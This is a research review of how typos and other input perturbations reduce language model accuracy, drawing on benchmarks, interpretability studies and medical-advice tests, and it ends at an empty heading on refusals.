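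The newest model in these experiments is GPT-5.4, which is no longer among the strongest available. With its reasoning mode off, so that it answered without first writing out intermediate steps, it lost an average of 9.3 points from neighbouring-key errors and 5.0 from swapped letters. A high score on clean text therefore does not guarantee resistance to typos. But the test had only 100 questions per benchmark and used the procedure that gave such large losses in small models. GPT-5.2, an earlier model, lost 0.8 points on MMLU with MulTypo's errors at the same nominal rate. Until someone runs both procedures on one model, we cannot tell how much of this difference comes from the benchmark and how much from the way the errors were made.

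Multiple-choice tests may also miss problems that appear in longer tasks. Liu and colleagues included IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. With typos at a rate of 70%, the share of instructions that GPT-5.2 followed fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, while its MMLU score fell by only 4.9 points. Some typos may again have changed the task, for example by misspelling a word that the answer had to contain. Ordinary messages don't have that many errors, but the gap between the two benchmarks suggests that a model can recognise the right answer in badly typed text and still miss what the user asked it to do.

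## Measurements inside the model: why a changed letter changes the answer

A typo can change a model's answer from right to wrong even when every number in the question is intact. Zhu and colleagues propose that a changed letter breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, which draw attention away from the facts the question depends on, so the model reasons from the wrong facts. They call this shift in attention "attention diversion". There is good evidence that changed letters damage the model's representation of a word, but much less evidence that misdirected attention independently causes harm.

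A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in Llama2-7B). In each layer, attention updates each token's list with information from that token and the ones before it. It gives each of these tokens a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. The feed-forward network then transforms each token's list separately.

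### Surviving tokens and added tokens

An input change can remove tokens from the question, add new ones, or do both. Hu and colleagues measured the two effects separately for eighteen of the input changes in HIVE, using each model's own tokenizer. The share of original tokens that survived correlated with the change in accuracy at r = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The share of new tokens correlated with it more weakly, at r = −0.28.

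The extremes fit this pattern. Speech compressed into textbook style kept 52.1% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while homophones kept 99.0% and lowered it by 0.3 points. Added tokens can also lower accuracy slightly. Fillers kept 94.7% of the original tokens but added 46% more, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

The correlation is weaker evidence about typos than it looks, because each of its eighteen data points is a kind of change and only six are keyboard errors. Most of the others imitate speech. A rewrite that removes half of the tokens also replaces much of the wording and may drop a fact, so the correlation can't show how much of the harm comes from lost tokens and how much from lost content.

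Hu and colleagues use the same rule to explain why replacing letters did about ten times as much damage as swapping or doubling them. But a swap also breaks up a one-token word, so token survival probably can't explain the whole difference. A more likely reason is that a swap keeps all the word's letters, which gives the model more to reconstruct it from.

### Fragmentation or extra length?

Misspelled words usually produce more tokens, so they might degrade answers simply by making the question longer. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.1-8B by adding neutral words to the clean question until it was as long as the misspelled one. They measured fragmentation as the number of new tokens divided by the number in the clean question.

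| Version of the question | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral extra words | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Neighbouring-key errors | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that fragmentation, not length, causes the loss. Their figures don't support so firm a conclusion. Neighbouring-key errors did only 2 points worse than neutral words, a gap that could easily be chance with 500 questions. Swapped letters fragmented the text just as much but did 2 points better than the neutral words. The researchers acknowledge that the swaps don't fit and rely instead on a regression over a larger set of answers.

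The regression covers 4,160 cases in which a model had answered the clean question correctly. If p is the probability that typos turn the answer wrong and x is a measurement such as fragmentation, the regression fits

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + βx

and reports e^β, the factor by which the odds of a wrong answer grow when x rises by one standard deviation. The factor was 1.93 for fragmentation and 1.26 for attention diversion. If 30% of answers flipped at average fragmentation, for example, about 45% would flip at one standard deviation above it. When the regression included the number of added tokens as well, the factor for fragmentation rose to 2.84, and extra length no longer predicted wrong answers.

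This is good evidence against length as the explanation, but weaker evidence that fragmentation is the cause. The cases combined error rates from 5% to 30% of words, and the regression doesn't hold the number of errors constant. Questions with more misspelled words are more fragmented, but the misspellings may also make them harder to read in other ways. Some of the apparent effect of fragmentation may therefore come from the number of errors.

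Zhu and colleagues also compared several kinds of input error in Llama-3.3-70B, using 100 questions per benchmark. One kind imitated the mistakes that software makes when reading scanned print, where it confuses characters of similar shape.

| Error | Words affected | Fragmentation, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 95% | 88% |
| Sound-alike words | 10% | 0 | 93% | 91% |
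| Neighbouring keys | 10% | 0.035 | 90% | 89% |
| Swapped letters | 10% | 0.048 | 79% | 89% |
| Scanning confusions | 10% | 0.061 | 91% | 89% |
| Scanning confusions | 20% | 0.154 | 93% | 91% |

Scanning confusions at the higher rate fragmented the text about three times as much as swaps did but barely changed accuracy. On BoolQ, no kind of error lowered the score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that scanning confusions leave pieces that are familiar from training, whereas swaps leave unfamiliar ones. They don't test this separately, and the swaps could change digits, which would also explain why only arithmetic suffered. Under either explanation, the amount of fragmentation alone does not predict how much accuracy falls.

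### How a model reassembles a broken word

Models must process word fragments even when the text has no errors. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east. The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four, so a missing capital can also break a word into more pieces. The paper proposes that a model develops an implicit vocabulary during training, which links groups of arbitrary tokens to the words they form.

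*From Tokens to Words* tested how well Llama2-7B recovers a whole word from its pieces when the letters are right and when they are wrong. The researchers took words that normally form one token and either split them artificially ("ca" and "ts" for "cats") or misspelled them. At each layer, they checked whether the entry in the model's vocabulary closest to its internal representation of the last piece was the original word. At the best layer, it was for over 80% of the split words but only about 40% of the misspelled ones. Counting matches at any layer raised the figures to 93.2% and 66%.

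A typo changes a word's letters and can also split the word into more pieces, and this comparison separates the two effects. Splitting alone did fairly little harm, so most of the failures came from the wrong letters and the unfamiliar pieces they produced. A model that reads single characters would avoid the splitting but would still receive the wrong letter. The test may understate recovery, because a representation can carry the right meaning without being closest to the right vocabulary entry, and the model can still recover the word later from the rest of the sentence.

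In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used interventions, which give stronger evidence than correlations, to trace how models reassemble split words. They also split words that are normally one token and found that some splits work much better than others. Llama2-7B processes "ad" + "vanced" much as it does "advanced" and continues with words like "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicts endings such as "raft", as if the "d" began a new word.

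The researchers then paired words that share a piece. For example, the model handles "poor" well when it is split as "po" + "or", but handles "error" badly when it is split as "err" + "or". They copied the output of one component from the "poor" run into the "error" run and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of the second layer moved the result 53% of the way. In another 6,254 pairs, which shared the first piece instead ("fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od"), copying the attention output made almost no difference, while copying the feed-forward output moved the result 53% of the way. Attention thus carries information from the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. The same pattern appeared in twelve models.

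The result most relevant to the attention-diversion account is that copying only the attention weights between runs changed almost nothing, because the effect depended on the information that the earlier piece of the word supplied. This suggests that when a model reassembles a word, what the pieces contain matters more than how much weight they receive. However, all the words were correctly spelled, so the experiment would need to be repeated with typos.

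The rest of the sentence can also help a model handle a damaged word. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave models definitions such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". For each model, they kept only the definitions it could solve, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word. Gemma 2 still solved 86% of the definitions with 2 billion parameters, 93% with 9 billion and 95% with 27 billion. But context before a word seems to help little with the early reassembly. In *From Tokens to Words*, leaving out the 100 preceding tokens lowered the recovery rates only slightly.

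Tsuji and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that do the repair. A neuron here is a single number inside the feed-forward network. They picked out the 0.5% of neurons that were more active for misspelled definitions than for both clean ones and correctly spelled ones split into equally many tokens. Then they switched these "typo neurons" off:

| Gemma 2 version | Intact: clean / typo | Typo neurons off: clean / typo | Random neurons off: clean / typo |
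|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 100% / 86% | 84% / 73% | 98% / 87% |
| 9 billion | 100% / 93% | 93% / 90% | 99% / 96% |
| 27 billion | 100% / 95% | 96% / 91% | 98% / 94% |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. But switching them off harmed clean text at least as much as misspelled text, which would be unexpected if they specialised in repairing typos. Tsuji and colleagues infer that the neurons also handle general grammar and word structure. They add that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disturb.

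The results for attention heads, which each compute their own set of attention weights, are weaker still. Switching off the heads that reacted most to typos lowered the largest model's accuracy on misspelled definitions to 67%, but switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered it to 33%. These results give little reason to think that large models have heads dedicated to typos.

A simpler explanation for much of the recovery is that models have seen many misspellings before. Text from the web presumably contains "definately" often enough for a model to learn that it means "definitely". None of these experiments tests this. If familiarity helped much, real misspellings should do less harm than artificial ones, but Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in most of their comparisons with Wikipedia errors. Some of those errors changed the meaning of the sentence, so the question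 is still open.

Most studies place reassembly in the early and middle layers, but researchers know less about how far an unrepaired error spreads. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of GPT-2, a 2019 model, for clean and altered text, layer by layer. Of six kinds of change, random characters and neighbouring-key typos made the states differ most. But they compared the states position by position, and a typo that adds a token moves every later word along by one position, so, as they point out, they were partly comparing different words. Their lowest error rate, 5% of characters, would also damage about 23% of five-letter words, well above the rate in ordinary typing.

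### Attention on the fragments

Zhu and colleagues define the diversion ratio as the share of attention that goes to misspelled tokens. In one example, typos expanded an arithmetic problem from 48 tokens to 63, fragments of the misspelled words received 67% of the attention in four middle layers, and the model answered 4 instead of 14. That example was chosen to show the effect, and the average ratios, with errors in 10% of words, are much lower. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for neighbouring-key typos and the second is for swapped letters.

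| Model | Attention on misspelled tokens | Average accuracy loss, four benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% / 10.1% | 14.6 / 15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% / 12.2% | 11.2 / 12.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6% / 18.6% | 12.4 / 17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.1% / 30.7% | 13.7 / 16.7 |

Misspelled tokens in Llama received attention roughly in proportion to their share of the words, so they probably did not divert attention from the other words. In Qwen they received three times as much attention, but accuracy fell by about the same amount. This comparison is imperfect because Qwen's attention layers have a different design. Attention and accuracy loss were also mismatched across benchmarks. In Llama, misspellings diverted less attention in arithmetic problems than in BoolQ, but accuracy fell more on the arithmetic problems.

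Diversion also did not predict which individual arithmetic answers would fail. In the same 237 GSM8K answers that showed how much altered numerals matter, it had no detectable effect (p = 0.65) after a regression controlled for the numerals, though the sample may have been too small to detect a moderate effect. Zhu and colleagues conclude that diversion does harm only when it displaces evidence that the question doesn't provide elsewhere. The larger losses from typos in the needed part of a problem are consistent with this conclusion, but also with the simpler explanation that those typos destroy the evidence directly.

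Fillers, unlike misspellings, attract the model's attention without damaging any word. In 80 questions given to Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the share of attention on fillers rose from 0.3% to 1.7% when casual speech replaced the written question. Deleting the fillers from the transcript did not restore accuracy, and training the model to attend to them less did not close the gap, so a shift in attention can accompany a loss of accuracy without explaining it.

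Zhu and colleagues also tried to suppress the diversion by reducing attention to tokens whose internal representations lay far from the average, which they expected to include the fragments. Accuracy fell further, by up to 31 points on GSM8K. They infer that the model needs the fragments to reconstruct the intended words. This agrees with *From Tokens to Words*, which found that the last piece of a word attends strongly to the earlier pieces in the first layers. But numbers and names may also have unusual representations, so the intervention could have removed useful information unrelated to typos.

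### Restoring attention, content or both

If typos damage both the content of the tokens and the attention between them, repairing each separately should show which matters. Zhu and colleagues first repaired only the content. In 100 arithmetic problems with neighbouring-key errors, they replaced about three damaged embeddings per problem with similar ones from the clean version. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. Content therefore seems to matter, but ten more correct answers out of 100 is limited evidence.

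The larger experiment used swapped letters in 10% of words and 100 GSM8K problems for each of four models. It worked as follows:

1. Run the clean problem and record its embeddings and the attention scores in every layer.
2. Match each token of the misspelled problem to a token of the clean one.
3. Run the misspelled problem again with the clean attention scores, the clean embeddings, or both.

The result is the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

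recovery = (accuracy after repair − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

A value of 100% means full repair, and a negative value means that the repair made things worse. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Restored | Llama (34 points lost) | Mistral (24 points lost) | Gemma (22 points lost) | Qwen (14 points lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% [−88, −8] | −25% [−87, +10] | −59% [−164, −3] | −164% [−625, −64] |
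| Content only | +56% [+24, +88] | +25% [−8, +56] | −27% [−100, +15] | +21% [−100, +83] |
| Both | +71% [+41, +103] | +54% [+17, +94] | +45% [+9, +79] | −50% [−300, +18] |

Restoring clean attention alone worsened results in every model, clearly so in three. This is the experiment's firmest result, and it rules out misdirected attention as the sole cause. Restoring the content alone clearly helped only Llama. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models, but Qwen appeared to do worse than with no repair. Qwen's interval is wide, ranging from severe harm to a slight benefit. It had lost only 14 points to begin with, so each question counts for 7% of its recovery score.

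In all four models, restoring content and attention together improved the result by more than the sum of their separate effects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that typos damage content and attention together and that neither can be repaired alone. But a model computes its attention from the tokens it receives, so giving it exactly the right tokens also restores the right attention. When the researchers put the exact clean tokens back, accuracy returned fully in all four models. They note that this was bound to happen, since it recreates the clean question.

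Both repairs may have been needed partly because of the method. When a typo had split one token into three, the content repair wrote the clean embedding into all three positions, so the model in effect read the word three times. The attention repair divided the clean token's weight among the copies, so it could have been correcting a side effect of the first repair instead of a second kind of damage. The swaps could also change numbers, and a model that attends perfectly to a wrong number still gets a wrong answer. Settling this would require repeating the experiment with the digits protected, on more than one benchmark and with several times as many questions.

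In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from HIVE's, found a more general limit to such repairs. They studied questions reworded without changing the task, and did not include typos. In Qwen3-32B, shifting part of the model's internal state for a reworded question back towards its state for the clean version corrected 13 of 27 wrong answers, while random shifts of the same size corrected none in 108 attempts. Whether an answer flips therefore depends on the direction of the internal change, not just its size. But the artificial shift had a substantially different effect from actually changing the words. A successful repair shows that the answer is sensitive to one part of the model, but doesn't fully explain the original error.

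### Why the same error spoils one answer and not another

The work on reworded questions also suggests why similar disturbances have such different effects. Before a model picks an option in a multiple-choice question, it gives each one a score. The clean margin is the distance between the right option and its closest rival:

margin = score of the correct option − highest score of any other option

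Qwen3-32B answered 399 of 500 clean questions correctly. The researchers reworded each of those 399 in six ways, and the model got 193 of the 2,394 new versions wrong. The clean margin alone predicted these failures well. When a failure was paired with a success, a score based on the margin ranked the failure as riskier about 87% of the time. Adding measurements of how far the rewording had moved the internal state, and how much that difference grew in later layers, improved the predictions further.

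Typos may work in the same way, but none of these studies tested this. If they do, a misspelling that the model only partly repairs would change an answer that was already close but not a confident one. Close answers probably also explain why some answers in HIVE changed between two runs of the same clean question. In the study of reworded questions, the order of the options also made a difference. Of 32 rewordings that caused a wrong answer in at least one of four orders, 28 did so in only one, and none did so in all four.

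## Tests where a wrong answer can cause harm: medical advice, crisis messages and refusals

Benchmarks usually count every wrong answer equally, but in medicine some wrong answers do more harm than others. If a typo changes a chatbot's advice from "see a doctor today" to "rest at home", a sick person may go untreated, whereas the opposite change may only send a healthy person to an unnecessary appointment. Safety-relevant accuracy means accuracy on the questions where a wrong answer can hurt someone: how urgent a complaint is, which drug and dose to take, whether the writer is in danger, and whether to refuse a harmful request.

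Average accuracy can stay the same while safety-relevant accuracy gets worse. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot for advice and 100 of them need a doctor:

| | Clean messages | Messages with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Need a doctor and get that advice | 95 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Can stay at home and get that advice | 800 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Right answers overall | 895 of 1,000 | 895 of 1,000 |

The typos triple the number of people the chatbot wrongly tells to stay at home, from 5 to 15, but its overall score is 89.5% with or without typos.

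### Patients' messages and advice to stay at home

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a message from the patient, and 147 health questions that people had posted on Reddit. The researchers altered each case in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, all lower case, a more uncertain or more emotional tone, and a different gender for the patient. They had removed cases in which gender mattered medically, so none of the nine changes should have affected the advice.

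Each model answered every version at least three times. Llama-3-8B then read the answers and extracted three decisions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should visit a clinician, and whether the patient needed some other clinical resource. For each decision, let bᵢ be the advice for the clean version of case i, pᵢ the advice for the altered version, and vᵢ the right advice according to clinicians. Each can be "more care" or "less care". The three measures are:

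- shift rate = share of all cases where pᵢ differs from bᵢ
- reduced-care rate = share of all cases where bᵢ is "more care" and pᵢ is "less care"
- reduced-care error rate = share of the cases with a clinician's label where bᵢ is "more care", pᵢ is "less care" and vᵢ is "more care"

The models' output was partly random, so the advice also varied between runs on the same clean message. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate between repeated clean runs from each rate. The table gives the differences in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both collections, with the paper's margins.

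| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly told to manage at home | Wrongly no longer told to see a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 ± 3.2 | 1.8 ± 1.6 | 1.1 ± 1.3 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 ± 2.8 | 3.1 ± 1.7 | 2.4 ± 1.4 |
| All lower case | 6.0 ± 2.4 | 4.6 ± 1.8 | 2.9 ± 1.4 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 ± 3.9 | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 2.0 ± 1.4 |
| Emotional tone | 12.9 ± 4.7 | 5.9 ± 1.9 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

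Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, although errors that reduced care became more common. As in the example of the 1,000 patients, other answers must have become right, offsetting the additional errors.

Overall, the study's nine changes shifted about 7% of the advice on managing at home and led the models to recommend it wrongly in about 4% of cases. Typos alone explain little of that 4%. They changed the advice about as often as the other alterations did, but the excess of patients wrongly told to manage at home was only 1.8 percentage points. Their effect on wrongly dropped visits was too small to distinguish from zero. Writing everything in lower case, which leaves every word correctly spelled, did more harm on both measures. A layer that corrected only spelling would therefore have left most of the harmful changes in place.

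The typos were also unusual. The program inserted or replaced a letter at 3% of positions, which would damage about 14% of five-letter words. The paper's example contains "pastV feWw days" and "gshould", with stray capitals that few people would type. Hu and colleagues found that random letters were the most harmful keyboard change, so these figures may overstate the effect of ordinary slips. But the researchers left the structured part of each cancer record intact, including the list of medicines, so the test provides little evidence about misspelled drug names.

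A repeat of the experiment without randomness leaves the size of the effect less certain. The researchers state that the altered messages changed 24% of the advice on average, compared with an assumed baseline of zero. But their results table also lists 24.0% for the baseline, and between 24.2% and 24.8% for typos. Typos changed nearly a quarter of the advice if the baseline was zero, but added less than one percentage point if it was 24%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

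After the program inserted extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. With most of the nine alterations, they were more likely to stop advising women than men to see a clinician, including when the women needed to. Advice on managing at home changed more often for men in several comparisons, but women were more likely to be wrongly told to care for themselves.

The result for extra spaces needs checking because the paper's example of a message with extra spaces has the word "male" inserted twice into a woman's question. This may be a publishing error, such as a blank-space symbol converted into a word. If the models saw the same text, the wrong gender marker could partly explain the gap between men and women.

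Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis with 1,333 case descriptions, most of them from medical licensing questions. Typos lowered accuracy by about 7%, and presenting the same cases as conversations made little difference. Writing the cases in capitals lowered accuracy by 8.0%, and replacing full stops with exclamation marks lowered it by 5.2%. These two changes leave the spelling intact but lowered accuracy about as much as typos did, so unreadable words are unlikely to be the main cause.

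### Typos, sound-alike words and missing words

A second medical study reached a more reassuring conclusion. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older type of language model that classifies text but can't hold a conversation. All three classified tweets by sentiment and medical abstracts by disease. The GPT and Llama models also answered questions about medical notes. Each test used 1,000 examples.

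The researchers damaged the text in three ways. They added typos, replaced words with others that sound the same, and removed words. One example was a question about how a drug affected a patient's "scleral icterus and overall quality of life". After they removed two words, the phrase became "scleral and overall quality of in". Without "icterus", which means jaundice, a reader can no longer tell what the question is about.

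The paper applies each kind of damage at three levels. It describes the typo levels as 10%, 30% and 50% of characters in one place, but as percentages of words in another. Each affected word had 20% to 50% of its letters changed, so even the lowest level was probably worse than ordinary typing.

Across 270 results, performance improved in 14% and fell by less than 5% in another 42%. These counts include several scores from the same run, however, such as accuracy and precision. Another count in the paper includes each combination of model, task, damage and level only once:

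| Change | Improved | Fell by less than 5% | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 1 | 16 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 0 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Counted this way, only 5 of 72 results (7%) improved. Removing words did the most harm and caused all four of the largest drops. The effects of typos and sound-alike words did not differ significantly. A spelling corrector can change "diabtes" to "diabetes" but can't restore missing words.

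The models also differed in how much their performance varied. In the count of 270, the GPT model accounted for 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 drops of more than half. BlueBERT never improved and never dropped by more than half. Averaging the three models' results would hide how unpredictable the GPT model was.

Joshi and colleagues call a result stable if it fell by less than 5% of its original value. That is a loose standard for medical advice, though it may be reasonable for sorting tweets. A model that gives 900 right answers out of 1,000 could give 36 more wrong ones, a 4% relative loss, and still count as stable. The label doesn't show whether any of those wrong answers are dangerous.

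Some of the improvements in score may not reflect better answers. One abstract described gallbladder cancer, which the dataset labelled as a digestive disease. The model first chose "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which was medically true but was scored as wrong. When the researchers damaged words such as "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the digestive category and gained a mark, although this answer missed the most serious fact in the text.

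### Errors in health terms and errors in other words

If errors in medical words cause most of the decline in answer quality, a correction layer could correct only a short list of those words. To check whether these errors matter more than others, Joshi and colleagues grouped the questions about medical notes by the share of damaged words that were medical. They then compared the groups' median ROUGE scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

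At the lowest level of damage, scores tended to fall as more of the damaged words were medical. At the two higher levels, the mix of words made no clear difference, presumably because too much of the text was damaged. In the examples the researchers read from the abstract-sorting task, errors in minor words such as prepositions had little effect, but errors in the terms that identified the disease lowered performance.

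This gives some support to keyword correction, because the difference appeared at the level closest to ordinary typing. But the evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not compare copies of the same question with a medical word damaged in one and an ordinary word in the other. Questions whose damaged words were mostly medical probably contained more technical language to begin with, which could have lowered their scores even without the errors. The researchers describe the pattern as unclear in the combined results and their reading of examples as preliminary.

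ROUGE is also a poor measure of danger, because an answer that says "take" instead of "do not take" shares almost all its words with the reference. Keyword correction could fix many of the errors that matter, but it would miss some of the most serious ones, because an ordinary word in the user's message can matter as much as a medical one. If a patient types "I have now taken the tablets" but meant "not", a correction layer that relies on a list of drug names and symptoms would not catch the error. It could also miss errors in numbers and units.

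### Exam questions with a few typos

*Ensuring Safety and Trust* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used a number of typos closer to that of everyday writing. It added between one and four typos, such as a missing letter or two swapped adjacent letters, to each of 100 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the United States medical licensing examination. The questions are typically a paragraph long, so only a few per cent of the words would contain an error.

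Typos did not significantly change GPT-4's accuracy. The eleven models averaged above 60% on three of the ten aspects of safety that the researchers tested, including tolerance of typos. Rewriting 100 MedQA questions in everyday language lowered GPT-4's accuracy much more, although a medical expert had checked that the meaning was the same. Wording mattered more than spelling, as it did for the second-language writers in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

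However, a 100-question test can miss a loss of accuracy that would matter to patients. If typos turned 11 right answers wrong and 3 wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by 8 percentage points, but the standard test for paired answers would give p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The result from Yang and colleagues therefore rules out a collapse in accuracy but not a loss of several points.

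Two further studies give weaker evidence in the other direction. *CancerLLM* (2024) presents a model for cancer records and tests how well it and another medical model write a diagnosis when 2% to 8% of the text is misspelled. Both models got worse as misspellings increased, but each averaged only about 12% on a measure of overlap with the correct text, so they were doing the task badly anyway.

The other study concerns law, where a wrong answer can also cause harm. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) examines whether legal benchmarks reflect the needs of people who represent themselves. Typos in every fourth, third or second word generally lowered three models' accuracy on legal multiple-choice questions. The paper suggests that some models lost enough more accuracy than others that the top-ranked model may change. However, the sample was small, and even the mildest condition put typos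 in 25% of the words.

### Why the medical studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use different measures. Joshi et al. and Yang et al. report average scores, while Gourabathina et al. count individual changes and separate those that reduce care. Overall accuracy on patients' messages also stayed level in Gourabathina et al., so the three studies agree on this point.

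The two studies also test different changes. The main figures in *The Medium is the Message* combine typos with changes of tone, gender and layout, and typos alone had a much milder effect. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, the most damaging change was removing words, which destroys information. Neither study's main result therefore measures the effect of a patient misspelling one symptom.

The 7% loss in diagnosis is harder to reconcile with the lack of a significant change in GPT-4's exam answers, because most of the cases in both experiments came from the same licensing questions. However, Yang and colleagues offered answer options, which may help a model work out a damaged word, while Gourabathina and colleagues asked for a diagnosis in the model's own words. Gourabathina and colleagues also used more typos, and their figure is an average that includes smaller models. The two results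 may not conflict, since 100 questions are too few to exclude a 7-point loss.

Exam questions also differ from the questions patients ask. Abinitha Gourabathina, lead author of *The Medium is the Message*, told MIT News that researchers often train and test models on medical exams, but people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is. Whether to see a doctor about a mild rash may be a close call, while a diagnosis has one right answer. The study of reworded questions by Hu, Wang and colleagues found that close answers flip most easily.

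In borderline cases, it would help to know how much a doctor's advice changes when the same message is badly written. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares how models and clinicians respond to changes in gender, style and format. It notes that some formats may hide or play down clinical information, in which case a change in the advice could be reasonable. A doctor would probably understand a message with typos or ask what the patient meant, so a similar comparison for typos would show which changes in the models' advice were avoidable.

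The models in these medical studies are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and today's leading assistants may read misspelled messages better.

### Misspelled drug names

Drug names are the obvious place to look for dangerous misspellings, because many are long, unfamiliar and similar to one another. Yet little or no published work seems to test whether misspelling drug names in patients' questions makes a chatbot's advice unsafe. The nearest evidence comes from invented drug names.

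Regulators and standards bodies give related drugs similar endings, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attached real endings to meaningless beginnings to invent drugs such as "dimicillin", then asked ten models what each drug was and whether it worked for a particular condition. The models often treated the invented names as real and described them as members of the class that the ending suggested. They were more cautious when the ending was also meaningless. Two models with extra medical training, Meditron3-7B and HuatuoGPT, were among the worst and often accepted completely meaningless names.

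The researchers also measured how much of a model's knowledge of a real drug depends on the ending. They compared the probability that the model chose the right definition for the real name (p_real), for an invented beginning with the real ending (p_ending), and for a name that was invented throughout (p_none):

ending score = (p_ending − p_none) / (p_real − p_none)

If the three probabilities were 90%, 76% and 20%, for example, the score would be 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.8, so the ending alone would account for most of what the model appeared to know. Of 653 real drugs, the ending was the main source of this apparent knowledge for 120 in OLMo-3 and 206 in Qwen2.5, both 7-billion-parameter models. The complete name was the main source for 115 in OLMo-3 and 157 in Qwen2.5. For most of the others, the models barely distinguished the real name from a meaningless one.

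These results suggest that a misspelled drug name could cause two kinds of failure. When the model identifies a drug by its full name, an error may make the name unrecognisable. In the experiment, replacing the beginning of such names usually removed the model's knowledge of the drugs. When the model relies on the ending, an error near the beginning may leave it confident about the drug's class but wrong about which drug it is. The second failure could be more dangerous because the answer still sounds right, yet doses, side effects and interactions can differ within a class.

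Models can confuse related drugs even when the user spells the name correctly. When asked about antazoline, OLMo-3 described how a different drug, naphazoline, works. It also attributed clinical trials of other cancer drugs with names ending in "-ciclib" to seliciclib. In a sample of 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real, 79% contained information that the researchers could trace to real drugs. Most answers that accepted invented names expressed no doubt.

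However, the experiment replaced the entire beginning of the name, whereas a typo usually changes one or two letters. A model may well recognise "amoxicilin" as amoxicillin, especially for common drugs whose misspellings appeared in its training data. The danger is probably greatest for rare drugs. When choosing a definition, OLMo-3 relied more on the name's ending for drugs that appeared less often in its training data.

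Specialised software doesn't necessarily handle misspelled drug names. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), a study funded by the drug company GSK, describes safeguards meant to catch drug names made up by a model that processes reports of side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not solve the problem of misspelled names, and suggest dealing with it when staff first enter a report, or later by checking fields that record the drug in a standard form. A public chatbot often can do neither, because it receives only what the user typed.

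### Messages from people in danger

None of the medical studies above measured whether typos stop a model from detecting that someone is at risk of suicide or in other immediate danger. Results on symptoms and exam questions are a poor substitute, because the right response to a crisis depends on detecting the danger, and a model can interpret every word correctly but still treat the message as an ordinary complaint.

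Overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring how well a model detects crisis messages when they are rare. If one message in 1,000 comes from a person in crisis, a model that misses all of them can still be right 99.9% of the time. Suppose a model recognises 90% of crisis messages when they are clean and 80% when they contain typos. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, but it misses twice as many people. A useful test would therefore report the share of crisis messages the model misses, with and without typos, and the share of ordinary messages it wrongly treats as crises.

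The test in these studies most like a crisis message is Joshi and colleagues' sentiment task, in which a model judged the emotion in a tweet. The GPT model's scores fell by 5% or more in 28 of 36 results, compared with 8 of 36 when it sorted medical abstracts. Short messages may be more vulnerable because they contain fewer clues to what a damaged word was. But Llama did not show this pattern, as its scores fell that much in 17 results for tweets and 21 for abstracts. The counts also include tests that removed words, and an ordinary tweet is very different from a message written in distress.

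People in distress may type less carefully than usual, so clean test messages could be especially unrepresentative of real crisis messages. Tests would need to use short, highly emotional messages with ordinary errors. They would also need to examine the reply, since a model could detect the danger and still fail to direct the person to help.

### Refusals that change with the wording

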